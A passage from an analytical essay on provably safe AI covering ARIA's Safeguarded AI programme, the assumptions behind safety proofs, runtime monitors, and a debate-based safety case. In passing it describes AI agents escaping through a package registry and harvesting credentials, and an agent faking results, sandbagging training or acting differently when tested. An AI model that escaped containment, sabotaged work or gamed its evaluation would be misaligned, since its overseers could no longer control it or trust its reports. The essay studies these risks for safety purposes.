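None of this refutes the claim that no known theorem is enough. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI makes model adequacy a condition by requiring the world model to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. It also requires the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, which is most of specification adequacy. Soares said most of the work would go into these two things, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to do that work one domain at a time.

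They differ from Soares and Yudkowsky mainly about how useful such partial work could be. Ammann describes the approach as a way to get valuable answers from AI systems that are too dangerous to talk to while keeping them contained, not as a solution to "ambitious alignment", the problem of giving a highly capable AI good goals. She limits it to systems that can't discover new physics, since an AI that could might do things no model allowed for. The argument against theorems has little force within that limit, because somebody can describe a substation, but it still holds for AIs that could discover new physics and for anything that talks to people.

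Containment also helps only if people use it. Hatfield-Dodds points out that, with a few lines of code, anyone can connect a capable question-answering AI to a robot and keep asking it what to do next, which turns it into an agent with no gatekeeper.

### Fifty-nine million pounds

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been testing the idea since 2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and initially directed. He wanted the programme to end by demonstrating, in at least one narrow domain, that an AI behind a gatekeeper would perform better than existing methods and be more robust. The leading candidates were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

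The larger aim was political. Dalrymple thought that governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if it became widely believed that this would make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in less than 15 years, and that gatekeepers would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for theorists lists 22 projects, including Vanessa Kosoy's, that together are supposed to produce a single book-length definition of languages for writing world models and specifications. ARIA set aside £18 million for a new organisation to train AI systems to use those languages. ARIA also budgeted £5.4 million for a first round of applications, and nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

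One of the nine projects, SAGEflex, concerns cars, batteries and other small devices on the grid. AI agents could learn to coordinate them, but the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that grid operators haven't adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. The project's first objective was a graded set of test problems. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of their work.

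In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have most of the skills the new organisation was meant to develop. The money went into better tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

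ARIA then dropped the second round of applications, worth about £8 million, which was meant to lead to working products in fields like energy. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's main programme page, the round was supposed to show that using AI through a gatekeeper is much less risky than giving everyone a general chat interface, but it assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and that assumption had turned out to be false.

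Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026 focuses first on cybersecurity, and ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that use AI to prove properties of real software and hardware. In 2024, ARIA had told applicants that verified software was outside the programme's scope because people already believed it was possible and valuable. The programme still plans to work on energy and supply chains later.

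By comparison, ARIA's reorganisation in August 2026 changed little. It moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. A notice on the page for Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) says that the old area's remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected.

### What Dalrymple changed his mind about

Dalrymple still thinks the original plan is technically possible. In the July 2026 interview, he said that people could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years, and safely extract answers to narrow questions, if humans can reliably audit the specifications.

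He no longer believes that all the important players will agree to adopt his method or an equivalent one, which he had assumed in everything he did between 2022 and 2025. He now thinks a general slowdown isn't politically feasible, partly because of a reported Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on foreign chip-making machines. He also thinks the work will come too late, because it would have to be ready now to serve its original purpose. In 2022 he expected it to take five to ten years, which he says others considered wildly optimistic.

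He has also become much more hopeful about AI systems themselves. The podcast's introduction reports that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. He expects many AI systems to have good values and to band together against those that don't, and he wants to give them tools for proving things to one another. He bases his optimism partly on published experiments but mostly on long conversations with successive models, and he says he can't pass on the evidence from those conversations.

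In the 2024 plan, nobody had to trust the AI, because people could rely on the model, the specification and the checker instead. In the new plan, the proofs are useful largely because trustworthy AI systems will use them, but no theorem establishes that these systems are trustworthy. Ammann, more cautiously, lists as one of the programme's open questions how much help people can get from AI without knowing how reliable it is.

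### What exists so far

Dalrymple said the work on world models that the programme had funded was "mostly so far" theory, with nothing yet that anyone could try out. A document of several hundred pages setting out the mathematics was due in September 2026, and he expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

Some parts of a gatekeeper already work well elsewhere. Lean's kernel checks proofs, AI systems find them, and seL4 has withstood professional attackers. Prebet and colleagues' highway proof combines a neural network with a model of the road and a specification. But neither Dalrymple nor ARIA reports a gatekeeper that has approved an AI's plans for a working grid or supply chain based on a checked proof. ARIA had hoped that an operator would be using such a gatekeeper by 2028, but it cancelled the round of funding meant to achieve this.

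Faster proving alone won't fill that gap. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity money, Ammann warns that getting the specification and the assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Her revised plan therefore funds ways to help people audit them, such as having AI search for surprising cases that a draft model allows. For the street, such a search might find the evening when every home draws its maximum at once, but it would be less likely to find the football match unless the model included television.

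## What a proof would have to be joined to

Suppose the search for surprising cases has stopped finding any, and the proof has gone through. Somebody still has to decide whether to rely on it. Kang and Kim, in their analysis of the escape through OpenAI's package registry, list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish:

1. The verifier is sound, which means that it accepts only genuine proofs.
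2. The theory, meaning the axioms and rules that the proof uses, is consistent.
3. The mathematical definitions are adequate, so the formula for "safe" means what people mean by the word.
4. The schema is adequate. The schema fixes what each symbol stands for in the deployed system, such as which of its network connections count as inputs.

The first condition has failed in practice, as the faults in Lean's kernel showed, but independent checkers make a failure much less likely. The second is about as safe as an assumption can be. Suppose a consistent theory proves that a program never does anything unsafe, but some run of the program, exactly as described, is unsafe. That run reaches the unsafe step after finitely many others, so the theory can also prove, step by step, that it happens. The theory would then prove both a statement and its negation, which a consistent theory can't do. The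 theory can't prove its own consistency, but every proof in it relies on that same assumption, which logicians have studied for a century.

The other two conditions roughly correspond to specification adequacy and model adequacy. The third is a little narrower than specification adequacy, because a formula can capture "never hits the wall" perfectly and still let the cart block the fire exit. Kang and Kim write that different proofs can share everything except the schema. Proofs can share the axioms and the definition of a prime number, but a definition of "safe" written for carts is no use for a DNA synthesiser. They are right that the schema needs the most attention, since an adversary can keep testing it on the deployed system.

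### Adding up the doubt

Let A be the statement that all four conditions hold. Harm happens either with A true or with A false, so

> P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A).

The first term is at most P(harm | A), the probability of harm if the assumptions hold, which is what a proof can bound. The second is at most P(not A), the probability that they fail. Therefore

> P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A).

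Suppose engineers prove that the chance of failure is at most one in a million if their assumptions hold, and they put the chance that the assumptions are wrong at 2%. Their bound on the total risk is 2.0001%. Another year spent improving the proof to one in a billion would lower it to 2.0000001%. If they instead spent that year measuring floors to check the assumptions, and reduced their doubt to 1%, the bound would roughly halve.

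*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about scientific reports on rare disasters. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

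Some reported figures are far smaller than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in a different context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater than the predicted risk.

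The calculation by Ord and colleagues is less pessimistic than the inequality above because it multiplies the chance of a flaw by the chance that the flaw leads to harm. With 2% doubt and a 1% chance that a failed assumption leads to harm, the total risk is about one in 5,000. Discounting the doubt this way is reasonable for a collider, where nothing is looking for mistakes in the safety report, but much harder to justify for a capable AI. OpenAI's agents were searching for the kind of gap the testers had left, and if a system searches well enough, a failed assumption may lead to harm nearly every time.

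To gauge how often careful arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also sort mistakes by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation.

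A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation mistakes, which can matter a lot. One safety study of the RHIC collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

Checking a calculation doesn't show that the model behind it is accurate, though. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers' model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and Lean could have verified all their arithmetic without detecting the omission.

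One remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, which Mangano co-wrote, has three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it fail. The first is that any black holes the collider produced would decay at once. The second is that if they didn't decay, they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced dangerous ones long ago. The third is that if they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

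The cart's owners could do something similar by fitting a thick rubber bumper. If the assumptions about the brakes and those about the bumper each have a 2% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.04%, provided the failures are independent. A wet floor can make the brakes less effective without affecting the bumper. But an overloaded cart is harder for both to stop, so somebody also has to check that the failures are independent.

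### Watching the floor

Engineers can also have the machine check its assumptions while it runs, as the monitor did on the street of electric cars. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) start from a safety theorem proved about a model and derive a monitor, along with a proof that the monitor checks the right things. As long as the checks succeed, the safety theorem applies to the current run. When a check fails, a verified fallback takes over.

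On the cart, the monitor would make two checks. Before a command reaches the motor, the monitor checks that the braking rule allows it. If the route planner orders full speed eight metres from the wall, the monitor discards the order and brakes. After each command, the monitor checks that the cart moved as the equations predict. On a dry floor, a tenth of a second of braking slows the cart from 10 m/s to 9.5 m/s. If the speed is 9.8 m/s instead, the floor must be wet, and the theorem no longer applies.

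The monitor may detect the problem too late for the fallback to help. A cart that uses the dry-floor figure starts braking 10 metres from the wall. When the monitor detects the problem, the cart is already braking, which is all the fallback would do, and it needs 24 metres to stop but has only 9 left.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves separate results for two checks, one for bad commands and one for departures from the model. A fallback can make up for a bad command because it replaces the command before it takes effect. It can make up for a departure from the model only if it intervenes at the moment the departure begins. Ordinary software can often halt when something goes wrong, but in the physical world "there is no way of reverting time". The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how far the real system can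 depart from the model. Without one, Mitsch and Platzer write, safety guarantees are impossible.

It would be better for a system to discover early that its model is wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a system with several models of its environment, each paired with a controller proven safe in that model. The system drops a model when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions allowed under every remaining model. It can also choose actions that help rule models out.

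The cart could start with a "dry" and a "wet" model and brake for a tenth of a second when it is 30 metres from the wall. If its speed falls to 9.5 m/s, it rules out "wet" and drives on. If its speed falls only to 9.8 m/s, it rules out "dry", keeps braking and stops about five metres short of the wall. This short test spares the cart from braking at 25 metres on every dry day. It assumes that the floor doesn't get slipperier after the test. It also needs a decent speedometer. If the readings can be off by 0.2 m/s, the two results overlap and the cart has to brake for longer to tell them apart.

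One of the models also has to be right. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the cart's speed falls to 9.9 m/s, which contradicts both models. The cart then has no model left and needs 49 metres to stop. There must also be an action that all the models permit. For a machine facing the two unmarked buttons, the only such action is to wait.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer had earlier tested monitors on a learning controller in a simulation of one car following another. The controller could choose freely among the actions the proof allowed. After 100,000 training steps, it crashed from none of 12,848 starting positions, while an ordinary learner crashed from 10,492. But it lost the car in front from 12,375 starting positions, so it followed properly in only about 4% of cases, compared with under 1% for the ordinary learner. The theorem kept the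 car from crashing, but the controller still had to learn nearly all of the driving.

They then deliberately made the model inaccurate by shifting the car's position at random 5% of the time. The monitored learner crashed from fewer than ten starting positions, while the ordinary one crashed from more than 10,500. When the shifts happened half the time, the monitored learner crashed from 41 starting positions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simple simulation.

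More debatably, this design lets the learner take any action, including unverified ones, once the monitor detects a mismatch, because a model that has turned out to be wrong gives no good reason to keep to the actions it permits. This is sensible for a simulated car, but a powerful AI built the same way would be freed from its restrictions just when people least understood its situation.

Monitors also have practical limits. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex states its checks in exact real arithmetic, which computers don't use, so a further tool called VeriPhy has to turn them into verified machine code. Some verified properties can't be monitored at all. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor is valid only if its readings of the world are correct. A wheel sensor can measure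 the cart's speed, but detecting a fire exit would require a camera and a neural network, and the guarantee would then depend on that network.

### Acts that nothing can undo

Stopping is a good fallback for the cart because it is nearly always safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and switching off an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never begun. A plan to switch a system off therefore needs its own proof of safety.

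Some actions have no fallback once they are done. If an agent publishes private data or releases a microbe, switching it off afterwards doesn't reverse the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harvested credentials there. A company can issue new passwords, but it can't make anyone forget what they learned by using the old ones. Mitsch and Platzer's result about bad commands covers only actions that the system can discard or undo immediately.

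The monitor therefore has to intervene before the act, which makes it much weaker. Each time the cart taps its brakes, the monitor gets a new measurement that may contradict the model. It has no such measurement before an agent sends an email, so it has to rely on the model's prediction of what the email will do, even though the model's accuracy is in doubt.

Designers can make more acts reversible, for example by holding outgoing messages for an hour, keeping backups that the agent can't reach, or having a factory ship ten units before it ships ten thousand. These measures give people time to notice a surprise while they can still act on it. When an act can't be made reversible, the agent can do nothing and ask somebody, as Plaut and colleagues' agents do. The certificate then also depends on the person who answers, and the agent is less useful the more often it asks.

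### Asking people about cases

A monitor that checks whether a cart behaves as the model predicts won't flag one that parks, as predicted, in front of the fire exit. To find faults in a specification, somebody has to compare it with what people want. One way is to describe situations that satisfy the specification to people who didn't write it, and ask whether the outcome is acceptable. A single convincing "no" shows that the specification is inadequate.

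A run of "yes" answers shows less. If people accept all of n randomly chosen cases, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of such cases are unacceptable. With 300 cases that is 1%, and getting down to one in a million would take three million judgements. The cases must also resemble what the machine will do, but a machine that searches for the highest score tends to end up in unusual situations. The judges also know only what is in the description, so they will approve a case if its description leaves out the fire exit.

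A more targeted method is to have people or programs search the specification itself for loopholes, as *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Testers normally attack only the finished system. The document lists research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. It warns that a specification may work well on every training and test input and still reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances.

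Sometimes the judges will disagree. Song and colleagues call this "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest using procedures that people already accept for settling disputes, such as voting. A certificate for a machine that affects many people would then have to name the procedure, since its result would determine what counts as "acceptable".

### A theorem inside a larger argument

Engineers can combine such different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use and ties each step of the argument to evidence. A theorem can be one piece of that evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the parts of such arguments, lists formal methods like theorem proving as one category among many.

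*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent could sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. To make it honest, the developers train it through debate. One player, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. A simulated human judge settles the smallest claims. The rewards are supposed to make honesty the best strategy for both players.

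The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Theorems would support the first two claims. For claim 1, the theorem would be that a suitable pair of players exists and that the estimator doesn't need vastly more computing power than the prover. For claim 2, it would be that a short debate gives almost the same answers as an impossibly long one that explores every argument.

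Neither theorem is sufficient by itself. The first shows that good players exist, but not that training will find them. An AI might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. The second theorem is useful only if the impossibly long debate would arrive at the truth, which depends on the human judges. The evidence for that would come from trial debates. Buhl and colleagues leave two evidence boxes in their diagram blank, including the one for the claim that slightly different probabilities wouldn't change the outcome of a debate. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument on this basis.

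Claim 4 is the only one about outcomes, and it has little to do with debate. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake is as harmful as a hostile AI could make it, and argue that there would be too few mistakes to cause a disaster. The two theorems about the debate game would therefore imply something about safety only when combined with facts about the data centre.

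The doubts add up here as well. If each of the four claims has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40%. A perfect proof of the mathematical parts of claim 2 would remove only part of that claim's 10%.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases of this type for taking the name from older safety-critical industries but not the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify deploying a system that already exists. The debate sketch is better in one respect, because its offline data centre and continued training are meant to limit the damage. But nobody has built the system it describes, and a sketch can't show whether a company would keep looking for hazards after launch.

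### Hours in service

Song and colleagues hope that numerical limits on risk could eventually give AI the kind of assurance that jet engines and nuclear reactors have. Those limits have a different basis from the ones a proof might supply, though they look similar. Aviation regulators commonly want a system's chance of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require running the system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

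Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of the components. If two independent components each fail once in 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The component rates come from long service records of similar parts, and the records of whole aircraft show whether the calculation was roughly right. Nuclear engineers make similar calculations for reactors.

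An operating record has an advantage over any proof because it counts failures whatever their cause. An engine that fails for a reason nobody put in the model still appears in the statistics. The record therefore limits both terms of the sum together, while a proof limits only the first.

AI developers can't easily build up such a record because they replace their models every few months, and each new model starts with no hours in service. Unlike an engine, an AI might also behave differently because it is being tested. Even a long, spotless record would be weak evidence of safety if the system was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

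People still have to decide with whatever evidence they have. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before the 1986 launch without any large statistical trials. It argues that the probability of disaster often has to come from experts' qualitative judgement, and that there is no alternative when a choice can't be avoided. The 2% doubt about the cart's assumptions would be a judgement of this kind, and so would the total after adding the proof's one in a million, however exact the proof.

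The planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* included Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, who have all argued for guarantees. The document says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, and that people can use it for AI-written code, the ordinary software around a model, and containment measures. But Song and colleagues write that, with current models and methods, nobody can use these techniques to give strong assurances about how a frontier system will behave. Since then, proofs about code have become far easier to produce, but proofs about models have advanced much less.
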